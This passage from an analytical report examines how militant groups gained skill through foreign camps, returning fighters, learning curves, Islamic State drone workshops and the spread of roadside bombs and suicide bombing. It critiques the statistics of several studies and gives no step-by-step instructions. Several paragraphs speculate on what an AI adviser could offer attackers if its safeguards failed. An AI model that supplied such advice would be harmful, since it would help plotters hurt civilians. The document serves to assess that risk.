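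This is organisational learning in RAND's sense, because the knowledge no longer depended on al-Muhajir alone. But el-Sawah had already fought in Afghanistan against the Soviet Union and in Bosnia, and knew something about explosives, so he had the absorptive capacity that most volunteers lacked. One career is also too little evidence to estimate how many students went on to teach.

The arrangement depended on places where teacher and student could work side by side, and such places became much harder to find after 2001. In 2008 an American drone strike in Pakistan killed Abu Khabab al-Masri, a chemist who had run his own explosives camp and taught al-Qaeda's operatives as a freelancer. Plotters bound for Europe or the United States still went to the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region, but they trained with whoever would take them, including Pakistani militant groups, the Islamic Jihad Union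 and local freelancers.

Pakistan was especially important for plots in Britain. Hegghammer cites a 2008 official estimate that three-quarters of British plots since September 2001 had links to Pakistan, and a count by Clarke and Soria in which seven of eight major British plots included somebody who had attended a camp. But a list of major plots will tend to over-represent trained people, because training can help make a plot major.

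Tønnessen's *Training on a Battlefield* (2008) found that foreign jihadists in Iraq learned largely on the job, in safe houses. They relied on local Iraqis for protection, and the growing use of suicide attacks turned those allies against them. Al-Suri also recommended learning in stages during operations. A newcomer would first observe, then help in a minor role, and later take a main part under an experienced commander. This method doesn't require a camp, but it still requires an experienced group that is carrying out attacks.

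### Practice and exposure

Camps abroad were attractive partly because practice at home was so risky. Kenney points out in his article for the National Institute of Justice that militants face a dilemma, since they can give themselves away by practising or by making mistakes because they practised too little. Police in Britain, Spain and the United States made practice much harder after the major attacks. Some organisers responded by cutting live practice, and might let students fire a weapon or set off a device only on the last day of a course. Their students knew the steps but had little hands-on skill. The dilemma is weaker for attacks that take hardly any practice, and for people who, like Breivik, have somewhere secluded to work.

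Training abroad moves the practice out of sight of the police at home, but the traveller has to cross borders and trust strangers, some of whom intelligence services may already be watching. Al-Suri gave up on large foreign camps for roughly this reason. From Yemen, Anwar al-Awlaki told Rajib Karim, a follower in Britain, to stay there instead of emigrating. Al-Qaeda's leaders came to discourage foreign training even though, as Stenersen notes, it improved an attacker's chances. They seem to have decided that the extra safety was worth the loss of skill.

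### How many came home to attack

Hegghammer's dataset, Jihadi Plots in the West, covers 106 attacks and plots in North America, Western Europe and Australia between 1990 and 2010, with 401 core participants. At least 107 of them had previously trained or fought abroad. The other 294 apparently went straight to an attack at home.

To estimate how many Western jihadists had gone abroad, he gathered 55 published figures from officials, journalists, academics and militants, and chose a deliberately low total of 945. On that basis, at least three times as many people left to fight elsewhere as attacked at home without leaving, and at most one in nine of those who left returned for an attack. The same figures could justify a total as high as 7,500, which would lower the share to about one in seventy.

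One in nine would still be a high rate. Hegghammer calls experience abroad one of the strongest known predictors of involvement in a domestic plot. The rate seems to depend heavily on where people went. In a 2013 article on the same research, he notes that Afghanistan and Pakistan had produced tens of fighters who later attacked the West, while Somalia had produced hardly any. All three countries offered combat experience, so the rate probably depends a lot on whether the host group wanted attacks in the West.

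*Foreign Fighter Returnees* examines 230 jihadists who came back to Western countries and finds that most attempted attacks came within a year of their return. That fits the idea that returnees bring home orders or fresh resolve, since they would have less reason to hurry if they brought only skill.

### Did returnees' plots do better?

In Hegghammer's dataset, plots that included a returning fighter were more likely to be carried out and to kill. Of the 49 plots with at least one returnee, plotters carried out 14 (29 per cent) and killed somebody in 8 (16 per cent). Of the 57 plots without one, they carried out 10 (18 per cent) and killed somebody in 4 (7 per cent). Hegghammer concludes that having a returnee raises the chance that a plot goes ahead by a factor of about 1.5 and doubles the chance that it kills. Marc Sageman, using different data on 60 plots, found that a returnee doubled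 the chance that an attack would go ahead.

The absolute differences are 11 percentage points for carrying out an attack and 9 for killing someone. With so few plots, neither is statistically significant on a standard test. Even a significant difference would not necessarily measure uplift from the camp, because people who reach a war zone may be more determined than those who stay at home, and the groups that send them back may also give them money and a plan.

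Christopher Wright (2016), in *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?*, analyzed the American cases from the same dataset and found the opposite. Plots that included a returnee were less likely to be carried out, and completed attacks that included one were less likely to cause mass casualties. Wright suggests that a known foreign fighter makes a plot easier for the police to detect and stop. *Sometimes they come back*, which extends the American data to 2017, reports the same pattern and offers the same explanation.

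The American evidence is thin, however. Hegghammer's original dataset has only 32 American plots. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counts four returnees who carried out attacks in the United States between 1980 and 2016, in three plots. One of these plots was the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and injured 1,042. With so few cases, one attack can change the result.

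Leduc (2016), in *Are returning foreign fighters dangerous?*, again covered the whole of the West and added plots up to June 2015, for a total of 175. The difference disappeared, with plotters carrying out 18 of the 76 plots that involved a returnee and 24 of the 99 that did not, or 24 per cent of each.

Subtracting Hegghammer's counts from Leduc's gives the counts for the later period, which Leduc does not compare with the earlier one. This assumes that Leduc kept Hegghammer's coding of the older plots, and he mentions no change that would affect these figures.

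| Period | Carried out, with a returnee | Carried out, without a returnee |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2010 | 14 of 49 (29%) | 10 of 57 (18%) |
| 2011 to June 2015 | 4 of 27 (15%) | 14 of 42 (33%) |
| Whole period | 18 of 76 (24%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |

Leduc's result therefore averages two opposite patterns. Until 2010, plots with returnees went ahead more often than other plots, and after that they went ahead less often. The later numbers are very small, so chance may explain part of the change. But in the later period al-Qaeda was also urging supporters to attack where they lived, which probably meant more simple attacks by people who had never travelled, and Western governments were becoming more worried about returnees.

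### Why the studies disagree

Leduc's most quoted finding, that returnees do not make attacks deadlier, concerns a different outcome from Hegghammer's. Leduc measured the total number of dead and injured. With every plot included, a cell made up entirely of returnees had about 115 more casualties than a cell with none, but the relationship disappeared when he removed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the September 11 attacks and the 2004 Madrid bombings as outliers. Hegghammer measured whether a plot killed anybody, so September 11 counts the same as a stabbing that kills one person. Leduc did not test whether returnees make a plot more likely to kill.

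Setting three enormous attacks aside is defensible because they are poor evidence about a typical plot, but they are also the attacks that people who worry about trained terrorists most want to prevent. Leduc described such events as rare and noted that the latest was more than a decade old. But his data ended in June 2015, five months before cells trained and sent by Islamic State attacked Paris.

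Some of Leduc's other conclusions go too far. In his regression on whether plots went ahead, the coefficient for returnees is negative, which would mean that they made an attack less likely, but he reads it as a 14 per cent increase. The coefficient is not statistically significant, and in a sample of this size that is a poor basis for saying that returnees have no effect. He also concludes that returnees are no more of a threat than anyone else in the population, but his data contain only plots, so they cannot show how likely a returnee is to join one.

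Broad definitions blur the comparison further. Hegghammer counts any military activity abroad, whether training or fighting, so a few weeks of drill and years of making bombs fall into the same category. Leduc says his study separates foreign fighters from people who had formal terrorist training, but he uses Hegghammer's coding, which doesn't distinguish them. If only a handful of returnees learned anything technical, counting them with the rest will hide much of any effect that training had.

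Researchers also have to decide what counts as a plot. *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe* (Jordan, 2012) leaves out alerts that led to no arrests but includes the "Europlot" of 2010, an apparent plan for hostage-taking attacks in Germany, France and Britain. Jordan counts it because of one arrest in Afghanistan and a drone strike in Pakistan that killed three alleged plotters. Counting such a case adds a failed plot to the record of people with ties abroad.

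Detection may affect the figures most. When police watch returnees closely, they are likely to stop their plots early, and each plot is then counted as a failure. A low success rate may therefore reflect good surveillance even if the plotters were skilled. Hegghammer points out that unsupervised returnees took part in both the Boston Marathon bombing and the murder of a British soldier in Woolwich in 2013. Sting operations can bias the figures the other way. Mueller and Stewart, whom he cites, judged that the authorities had essentially created or greatly assisted 24 of 50 American cases. Such plots almost never succeed, and if most of the people targeted in them had never been abroad, counting these plots makes returnees look more capable by comparison.

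The studies are compatible if ties abroad bring both skill and exposure. A returnee may know more than a beginner but also be easier to find, and which matters more depends on how closely the police are watching. Skill seems to have mattered more in Hegghammer's period, and exposure in the American cases and the later years. This is a plausible reading of the results, but none of the studies measures the two effects separately. *Sometimes they come back* reports a pattern that fits this reading. Successful American attacks by more than one person were becoming rarer, except for attacks by close relatives, who already trust each other and don't need a camp to find an accomplice.

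An AI adviser, if its safeguards did not stop it, could supply the part of camp training that al-Qaeda was already teaching by letter. It could not supervise practice, vet recruits or give them comrades they would be ashamed to let down. A learner could get its advice without crossing a border or meeting anyone under surveillance, so the police would lose one warning sign, although a company running the model might notice the conversation. Losing that sign matters most for attacks that take little practice, which are also the attacks for which advice is least necessary. For harder attacks, the learner would still have to practise at home and would face Kenney's dilemma again.

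## Trial and error in groups that fight for years

People who plan a single attack at home have few chances to practise. A group that fights for years can practise through its attacks, each of which tests its weapons, plans and members. Some members may die, but the survivors can do better next time. This learning by doing builds the tacit knowledge that manuals and forum courses mostly failed to pass on. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, call it perhaps the most valuable source of knowledge an organisation has.

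### What practice costs

Some members of the Provisional IRA died developing its mortars. Other groups lost money and exposed their plans. In 2002 American supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, tried to buy parts for a drone programme. One system that they expected to work over five miles lost its signal after 200 metres, and a member of the network emailed the seller to ask about returning it. Prosecutors later quoted the email in an indictment. Failed attacks can reveal as much, since they leave wreckage for investigators and warn the enemy what to expect.

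A group must also be able to judge what went wrong. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that most militant groups must put survival first and cannot spare people to review their performance, so deliberate learning often begins only after a crisis has exposed the limits of their methods. Success can slow learning too. They cite the organisational scholar James March, who found that organisations generally prefer refining what they already do to trying something new. A group that is good at one kind of attack has little reason to experiment until defences against it improve.

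Outsiders can misread the experiments that groups do run. RAND warns that an operation that seems to harm a group's interests may look quite different if an analyst asks what the group was trying to learn from it.

### A formula for getting faster

Factories tend to make each aircraft faster than the one before, and surgical teams speed up as they repeat an operation. Researchers describe this with a progress curve, or learning curve. A team led by the physicist Neil Johnson applied the same curve to insurgents, treating each day on which they killed at least one coalition soldier as a unit of output. Their paper, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011), used public records of military deaths in Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003, both up to the summer of 2010. A later version in *Science*, *Pattern in escalations in insurgent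 and terrorist activity*, extended the analysis to terrorist groups worldwide.

The formula is T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b), where T(n) is the number of days between the nth and (n+1)th fatal days in a province, so T(1) is the gap between the first two. The exponent b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. If b is zero, they stay the same, and if it is negative, they grow.

Suppose T(1) is 100 days and b is 0.7, both invented figures. The gap before the tenth fatal day is then 100 × 10^(−0.7), or about 20 days. The table shows what happens if T(1) halves or b rises to 0.8.

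| | Gap before the 10th fatal day | Time from the first fatal day to the 10th after it | Gap before the 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(1) = 100 days, b = 0.7 | 20 days | 397 days | 4 days |
| T(1) = 50 days, b = 0.7 | 10 days | 199 days | 2 days |
| T(1) = 100 days, b = 0.8 | 16 days | 357 days | 2.5 days |

An AI adviser might shorten T(1) by helping a group achieve its early successes sooner, or raise b by helping it learn more from each attempt. Johnson and colleagues did not study AI, so this is an interpretation of their results. Raising b from 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't catch up with halving T(1) until the 1,024th fatal day, which few groups reach.

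The example assumes that T(1) and b can change separately, but across the Afghan provinces they moved together. Later gaps shrank faster in provinces where the first gap was longer. Johnson and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship, b = 0.91 × log₁₀T(1) − 1.25. On that line, a province with a first gap of 100 days reaches a gap of 27 days by the tenth fatal day, and one with a first gap of 50 days reaches 25, so the head start has almost disappeared.

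Some of that relationship may be an artefact of fitting lines to scattered points, because a line that starts too high also tends to fall too steeply. But the relationship is still a reason to doubt that early help would give a group a lasting lead.

### Why the gaps shrink

Johnson and colleagues explained the curve as an arms race between insurgents and soldiers. They imagined the insurgents' lead moving up or down one step at a time, as if by coin toss. After n tosses, the typical size of the lead is about the square root of n. If a bigger lead means more frequent fatal days, the gaps between those days shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), so b is 0.5. In this model, b is near zero if soldiers match every advance at once and 1 if they never adapt. The provinces' values of b were scattered around 0.5.

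On this account, b measures how fast the insurgents learn compared with the army. An adviser that helped both sides equally might leave b unchanged.

The formula came fairly close in some retrospective tests, in which the team used only the first gap in a province and the pattern elsewhere to estimate fatal days up to several years later in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah. But only about half of all provinces had enough fatal days to produce a curve, so the places where insurgents seldom succeeded are missing. In Iraq the gaps generally began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge, and the main comparison stops before then. The curve therefore describes insurgents who were gaining ground, and it does not show that practice always leads to faster attacks. In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson summed up the pattern as "practice makes perfect", but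 the article also reports that the pace of fatal attacks held steady in Kabul and Zabul.

### Learning or recruiting?

A group can also attack more often because it has more people. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) models this without any learning. A small cell carries out an attack, the publicity brings in recruits, and the recruits form new cells. Each cell still takes just as long to prepare an attack, but the cells work in parallel. If every attack adds the same number of cells, the number of cells grows in step with the number of past attacks, and the gap between attacks shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is the same curve with b equal to 1.

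They tested the model on 910 organisations active between 1968 and 2008. The median gap was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. They estimated b at 1.0 (standard error 0.1), as the model predicts. Using rough size estimates for 80 groups, they also found that larger groups had shorter gaps between deadly attacks.

They took the estimate of 1.0 as a sign that learning matters less than recruitment, since learning on top of recruitment should push b above 1. This is persuasive only if each attack brings in a constant number of fighters. If recruitment slows as a group ages, recruitment alone would give a lower b, and learning could raise it to 1.0. Some of the drop in the median may also come from a change in which groups are being compared. Groups that attacked quickly from the start were more likely to reach a twenty-fifth attack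 before the data ended, while slower groups dropped out of the comparison.

Success rates would help to separate the two explanations. A group that is learning should succeed in a larger share of its attempts, while one that is only recruiting should make more attempts but fail as often as before. Johnson's team counted only fatal days, so they could not make this comparison. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on a political science blog, shows how much the team's data left out. The team recorded 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, while military records showed at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or that troops had found. In Iraq the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. The curve was therefore based on about 2 per cent of the known bombs in Afghanistan and 1.4 per cent in Iraq. The critique also objects that the theory leaves out civilians, although both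 sides were competing for their support, and that the team dismissed rival explanations after doing little more than looking at two charts.

It is unclear from the evidence how much of the speeding up comes from learning. Recruitment probably explains much of it, because extra people increase the number of attacks directly, while learning does so only by improving results. This matters for uplift because advice can help a group learn but doesn't give it more members. To speed up a group that is short of people, an AI system would have to do some of the work itself.

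Clauset and Gleditsch thought terrorism was hard to automate because people must plan each attack around a particular target and place. They expected this to hold even for cyberattacks unless general artificial intelligence advanced. AI agents can now do long software tasks with little supervision, so this limit is weaker for cyberattacks than when they wrote, but physical attacks still need people on site.

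### Practice and deaths

Experience did not make individual attacks deadlier. In Clauset and Gleditsch's data, a group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while groups that had already carried out more than 100 deadly attacks killed an average of 5.1 people in each later one. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often. This conflicts with the common view that only experienced organisations can commit mass murder, but it does not show that skill is irrelevant. Some experienced groups deliberately limit casualties because a massacre can provoke a crackdown or repel supporters. We can also learn little about the hardest kinds of attack from an average across all weapons.

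Few groups carry out enough attacks for long practice to matter. Clauset and Gleditsch say in one place that 23 per cent of groups carried out more than ten attacks, but in another that 87 per cent carried out ten or fewer, which implies that only 13 per cent carried out more. Among groups that reached a twelfth attack, the median time from the first to the twelfth was 4.4 years. A group has to survive that long, and keep enough of its experienced members, to benefit from this much practice.

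### How groups take up new technology

A learning curve describes a group repeating much the same task. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe what happens when militants take up a new technology, in an adoption curve with four stages:

1. Early adoption, when a group tries the technology and mostly fails.
2. Iteration, when companies improve the product for ordinary customers and the group improves along with it.
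3. Breakthrough, when the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. Competition, when governments and companies respond with countermeasures.

Drones are one of their two main cases, alongside social media. In 1994 Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a remote-controlled helicopter in an assassination and crashed it. At its peak the cult had an estimated fortune of more than $1.5 billion, and its members included science graduates of leading universities. In 2002 Colombian troops found nine model aircraft in camps of the FARC, a guerrilla army. The government said the group meant to fill them with explosives. Hizballah succeeded in flying a drone over Israeli towns in 2004, but Iran had supplied the aircraft and trained the operators.

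Later plotters with better equipment also failed. In 2011 Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate in Massachusetts, planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with GPS-guided model aircraft. The aircraft he obtained could carry only a fraction of the load he had counted on, and the supposed al-Qaeda members he was working with were undercover agents.

The main change over the next few years was that commercial drones became cheaper, more reliable and easier to fly. Companies made most of these improvements for hobbyists and film-makers. A militant who bought such a drone needed far less skill than Aum's engineers had needed. This differs from learning in RAND's sense, because the group can use the knowledge built into the product without understanding it.

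The adoption curve is of limited use for forecasting. The failures and the breakthrough came from different groups, so the curve does not show one organisation improving. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues also say the pattern is not deterministic, because some groups never succeed and others succeed at once and then disappoint. A model that allows for all of these outcomes is hard to prove wrong. Its most useful lesson is that early failures with a consumer technology are weak evidence about later attempts, because the product may improve even if the group does not.

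### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State reached the breakthrough stage with drones in 2016 and 2017. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, dates the planning to at least a year before this seemingly sudden success. Kurdish forces reported an attempted attack with an explosive drone in December 2015. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January 2017 the group was releasing video of small bombs falling from modified hobby drones, and in the spring it carried out between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, described a day in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

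Members bought simple commercial drones and added cheap parts, using substitutes when the parts they wanted ran out. They also used drones to film, to watch the enemy and to guide suicide drivers. Buying the equipment took more organisation than modifying it. Purchases went through at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and some were made through front companies that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up. One of the brothers, Siful Haque Sujan, also worked with Junaid Hussain, the remote coach. The drone campaign peaked more than a year after an American strike killed Sujan in December 2015, so the group had evidently not depended on him alone.

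Islamic State also tried to learn from its drone flights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* introduces 21 internal documents recovered in Mosul. They include a four-page form with checks to make before and after a flight, boxes for the type of mission and space for comments afterwards. In RAND's terms, the forms could turn a pilot's experience into something the group could store and distribute. But Rassler found only two completed forms in the collection, from two Iraqi provinces, and they do not show that anybody changed a design or tactic because of the comments. The forms also compromised the group's secrecy, because Iraqi forces captured them and researchers published them.

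The bombing spread fear and wounded many people. In February 2017, a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital was treating at least ten victims a day. But the attacks killed few people relative to their number. Military officials believed the attacks had killed more than a dozen people in total, although there were 60 or more a month at the campaign's peak.

### Workshops and safe territory

Islamic State took the same approach to ordinary weapons on a much larger scale. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, entered eastern Mosul with Iraqi forces in late 2016. Its *Standardisation and Quality Control in Islamic State's Military Production* describes output in the tens of thousands. According to the passages that Rassler quotes, a central authority issued precise technical guidelines, different factories handled different stages of production,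 and inspectors approved the finished weapons. Managers reported on output and quality so that the central authority could plan its supplies. James Beavan, whose teams gathered evidence at six factories near the city, told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that the quality was "way beyond what we have seen before" from insurgents.

Such standards reduce the need for trial and error. Once one workshop finds a method that works, others can follow the guidelines without repeating its failures, and a new worker can learn one stage without understanding the rest. The Provisional IRA passed on improved mortars in a similar way, but Islamic State had far more workers and machines.

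The Islamic State also held territory, which Rassler calls a "critical enabling factor" because it gave the group factories, manufacturing equipment and captured explosives. Territory also let the group survive failed tests. A failure in Mosul might destroy a drone or injure a worker, but neighbours could not report it to the police, as they could have with Ferdaus in Massachusetts.

The end of the drone campaign fits this explanation but cannot prove it. In September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones, and by then it had lost Mosul and was losing Raqqa. But that summer American aircraft had also destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who were said to be responsible for the drones. DJI, a large drone manufacturer, had programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon had begun a $700 million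 programme of countermeasures. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Holding territory had let the group practise on a large scale, but it also made the workshops fixed targets that were easier to bomb. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues conclude that losing its territory cost the group at least some of its ability to refine its drones.

If its safeguards did not stop it, an AI adviser could help a group interpret accurately reported failures, as it might have helped the Provisional IRA's engineers. It could also help the group choose among commercial products and draft forms and standards like those Islamic State's officials wrote for themselves. The group might then need fewer attempts to reach a working method, and would lose fewer people and less material. The adviser could not supply recruits, factories or a safe place to fail, or protect the group from an enemy that was also learning.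 If groups speed up mainly because they grow, better advice would change the pace of their attacks less than one would expect from the learning curve.

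## How roadside bombs and other techniques spread between groups

Islamic State's workshops could avoid repeating one another's failures because they belonged to one organisation. Separate groups can do the same if one passes on what it learned from its own failures. An AI adviser would struggle to improve on this help, since the people who give it have often used the technique in a war.

It is often hard to tell whether one group has helped another. If the same kind of bomb appears in two countries, one group may have learned from the other, but both may have worked it out separately, or fought similar enemies and bought the same products. It helps to ask what, if anything, passed between them. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (RAND, 2007), a study of how terrorist groups exchange technology, distinguishes between watching what another group does, learning from descriptions, receiving an object,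 and learning in person.

### From Lebanon to Iraq

Insurgents have made bombs for so long that IEDs as a whole have no single traceable source, but some types are easier to trace. In the 1990s Hizballah used armour-piercing roadside bombs against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon, and similar bombs appeared in Iraq after 2005. Stenersen reports that Shia militias used these bombs, most of which were fairly sophisticated weapons imported from Iran. Because the imported bombs arrived finished, the militias did not need to know how to make them.

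Iran linked the two wars because it had armed Hizballah for years. Trainers also travelled. In March 2007 British special forces in Basra captured Ali Musa Daqduq, a Hizballah member. The American military then held him and accused him of training Iraqi militiamen.

Some fighters in Iraq also tried to make cruder versions, and somebody, apparently in a Shia militia, filmed the method. Members of al-Fallujah, a forum affiliated with al-Qaeda, later added their logo to the film and credited it to "The Party of Satan", probably a jibe at Hizballah, whose name means Party of God. Norwegian researchers first spotted the film on a jihadist forum in February 2011. Stenersen calculates that the device took more than five years to get from the Iraqi battlefield to an instruction video on a forum.

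The figure is approximate, since the researchers may have missed an earlier posting and it is uncertain when work on the device began in Iraq. It also measures only how long the method took to become public. People in touch with the makers could have learned it years earlier, and people who watched the film may never have built a working device.

Even so, Stenersen sees the delay as a reason to doubt that the internet did much to spread techniques between battlefields. Most jihadist groups could already edit and distribute videos quickly, so she thinks the delay was probably deliberate. A group may have good reason to keep a successful method private, because its enemies watch the same forums.

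Some videos did reach distant sympathisers. Marwan El Hindi wanted to show recruits in Ohio a Hizballah video, and he also had a slide show by the Islamic Army of Iraq, an insurgent group, on planting bombs. Even with this teaching material, his cell still looked for a trainer.

### From Iraq to Afghanistan

Bombings in Afghanistan rose quickly after 2005. Agence France Presse's *Bombings Triple in Afghanistan in 2006* (2007) gives a British minister's estimate of about 500 IED attacks in 2005 and 1,525 in 2006. These totals include suicide attacks, which rose from 25 to about 150. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost* counted at least 136 suicide attacks in 2006, close to the minister's figure, but only 189 bomb attacks of all kinds, about an eighth of his total. Outsiders probably missed many roadside bombs that hit soldiers or nobody, so the figures for suicide attacks are more reliable.

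Several reports from the time describe people bringing methods from Iraq. In January 2006 RSIS (2006), a research school in Singapore, relayed reports that the Taliban had reorganised into cells of 10 to 25 fighters, each including an al-Qaeda member or another Arab fighter who taught tactics common in Iraq. That September a Taliban fighter told The Christian Science Monitor (*Taliban adopting Iraq-style jihad*) that bringing the Iraqi model to Afghanistan was "part of our strategy". He may have been boasting, but the reports of Arab instructors came before most of the rise in attacks, which supports his claim.

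The idea of suicide bombing could spread without an instructor. The tactic was almost unknown in Afghanistan before September 11, 2001. RSIS describes it as unknown, but al-Qaeda had used suicide bombers to kill Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Taliban's main Afghan opponent, two days earlier. In September 2005 a bomber on a motorcycle rammed a convoy of buses carrying Afghan soldiers in Kabul, and at least 12 people died. The Jamestown Foundation's *Taliban Resurgence in Afghanistan* reports that observers already saw the attack as an import from Iraq.

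The Taliban adopted suicide attacks faster than they became good at them. Human Rights Watch counted 136 suicide attacks, at least 80 of them on military targets. Those 80 killed 37 combatants and 181 civilians. RAND's definition of learning requires a benefit to the group, so some of this adoption would hardly count as learning.

A UN report gives the best-known estimate of how fast devices moved. According to China Daily's *Al Qaeda gains recruits from Iraq war* (2006), experts working for the Security Council wrote that new explosive devices were in use in Afghanistan "within a month of their first appearing in Iraq". They also mentioned reports that Taliban members had trained in Iraq and Somalia. The news site OODA Loop adds that the report cited this speed as an example of how the Taliban benefited from their close relationship with al-Qaeda and other foreign groups.

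The UN experts' figure of one month is the time until another group used a device, while Stenersen's five years is the time until an instruction video appeared on a forum, so the two are not directly comparable. "New explosive devices" could also mean anything from a new design to a small change in an old one. Still, the gap suggests that a group with contacts in other groups could get a new method long before an isolated person could find instructions for it. For the Taliban in 2006, the best help available without AI was a fighter who had recently been in Iraq, and even a very good chatbot might have added little to that.

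Roadside bombs and suicide attacks became common weapons of jihadist groups in West Africa in the 2010s. Boko Haram, a Nigerian group, carried out its first suicide bombings in 2011, and some of its members had reportedly trained with al-Qaeda's affiliates elsewhere in Africa. By then the modern form of the tactic was almost thirty years old, and Boko Haram could have learned of it from the news. The reported training therefore matters only for how well its members carried out the attacks.

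### What the teachers wanted

RAND examined 11 militant groups in the Middle East, South America and Southeast Asia and found that both sides gained something practical in most exchanges of knowledge. Brian Jackson, who co-wrote the study, said that this shared benefit usually drove the relationship, "not just shared philosophies or goals".

| Teacher and student | What the student gained | What the teacher gained |
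|---|---|---|
| Jemaah Islamiyah and Filipino militants, on the island of Mindanao | Training in bomb-making and remote detonation | Safe havens for its members |
| Provisional IRA and the FARC, in southwest Colombia | Remote detonation, mortars and guerrilla tactics | Cash and a place to test its own weapons |

The Provisional IRA had gone through years of misfires and lost several members working on the weapon involved in the Colombian exchange. Its instructors passed that experience on to the FARC. In return, the Irish group could use a demilitarised zone, an area from which the Colombian government had withdrawn its forces, and experiment there far more freely than in Northern Ireland. Territory was useful to both sides, as it was to Islamic State.

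RAND credits the training with improving the FARC's urban warfare in 2001, and Jemaah Islamiyah's instruction with helping to increase attacks in the Philippines from 2003 to 2005. Both claims are plausible, but the effects are hard to isolate. Some FARC members had already trained in Vietnam in 1990, and the group had picked up Vietnamese methods second-hand from other Colombian groups that had learned them in Cuba and El Salvador. It also had more than thirty years of its own combat experience. In the Philippines, more recruits or weaker policing could also have raised the number of attacks.

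The exchanges show that a group with nothing to offer may struggle to find a good teacher. It would not have to provide a safe haven or a share of drug money to use an AI model.

### How suicide bombing spread

RAND studied groups that were already known to exchange technology, which makes it hard to say how much contact matters in general. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared groups that took up suicide bombing with groups that did not. The tactic is a useful test because it needs little money or equipment. The hard part, he argues, is organisational. A group has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently from other members, and replace them afterwards. He describes two ways in which it can spread:

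- Direct diffusion, when groups train together. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where Hizballah apparently trained some of them.
- Indirect diffusion, when a group hears about another's methods and copies them. Hamas took up suicide vests after reports that the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, had used them.

Al-Qaeda chose to learn directly from another group even though it had money, weapons and committed members. In the 1990s Osama bin Laden sent senior operatives, including some from the cell in Kenya, to Hizballah to study its 1983 bombing of the American Marine barracks in Beirut. They took careful notes, and al-Qaeda used what they had learned to bomb two American embassies in 1998. The two groups had serious theological disagreements, but these evidently mattered less to bin Laden than Hizballah's experience.

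Horowitz started with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He used logistic regression, which estimates how characteristics change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and found that groups were more likely to adopt the tactic if they were religiously motivated, were based in Lebanon or in Israel and the Palestinian territories, or had a strong link to al-Qaeda.

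In his fullest model, the coefficient for an al-Qaeda link is 1.80, so the odds of adoption were about six times (e^1.80) as high for a linked group as for a similar group without the link. The standard error is 0.80, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 29 times. The link probably mattered, but its effect could have been small or very large.

His other main finding is that younger groups adopted the tactic more readily, at least among religious groups. He argues that established groups have commanders whose standing depends on the old methods and who can block a new one. The estimated chances of adoption were as follows.

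| | Newest groups | Oldest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Religious motivation | 61% | 2% |
| No religious motivation | 8% | 6% |

The age finding is much weaker than these numbers suggest. Horowitz measured a group's age as the years between its founding and 2006, so Hamas, founded in 1988, gets an age of 18 although it had taken up suicide bombing by the mid-1990s. The "young" groups in his data are therefore those that formed recently, when the tactic was already famous. The sample also starts in 1968, so it appears to include groups that had disbanded before Hizballah's first suicide attack in 1982. Those would count as old groups that failed to adopt the tactic, although they never had the chance.

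Horowitz anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the groups that took up suicide bombing in the 1980s and 1990s were young when they adopted it. But most militant groups are young at any given moment, so the ages of adopters mean little unless compared with the ages of other groups in the same years.

Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case of suicide bombing and found that it no longer supported Horowitz's theory once they dealt with problems in his research design. They argue that groups adopt the tactic because they share a circumstance, facing technologically superior enemies. In a later exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, they add that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers another explanation, that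 the tactic takes hold more easily in collectivist cultures.

These criticisms weaken the argument about age more than the argument about contact. But groups with links to al-Qaeda often fought the same kinds of enemy and shared its beliefs, and some may have formed those links because they already wanted to carry out such attacks. Horowitz concedes that a group may look for a teacher after deciding to use a tactic, and replies that this at least shows there was something to teach. The reply is reasonable, but if it is right, contact affects how well a group carries out an attack more than whether it tries.

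Horowitz also reports that nearly every group that adopted the tactic had a direct or indirect link to an earlier user. He counts reading about another group in print media as an indirect link, and almost any group could have done that.

Some groups with foreign contacts, including the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA, never adopted suicide bombing. Horowitz points out that the Provisional IRA judged its operations partly by whether its own members survived, which rules out suicide bombing. It did force other people to drive car bombs by threatening their families. The FARC reportedly tried suicide bombing and failed, so learning from one skilled group did not prepare it for every tactic.

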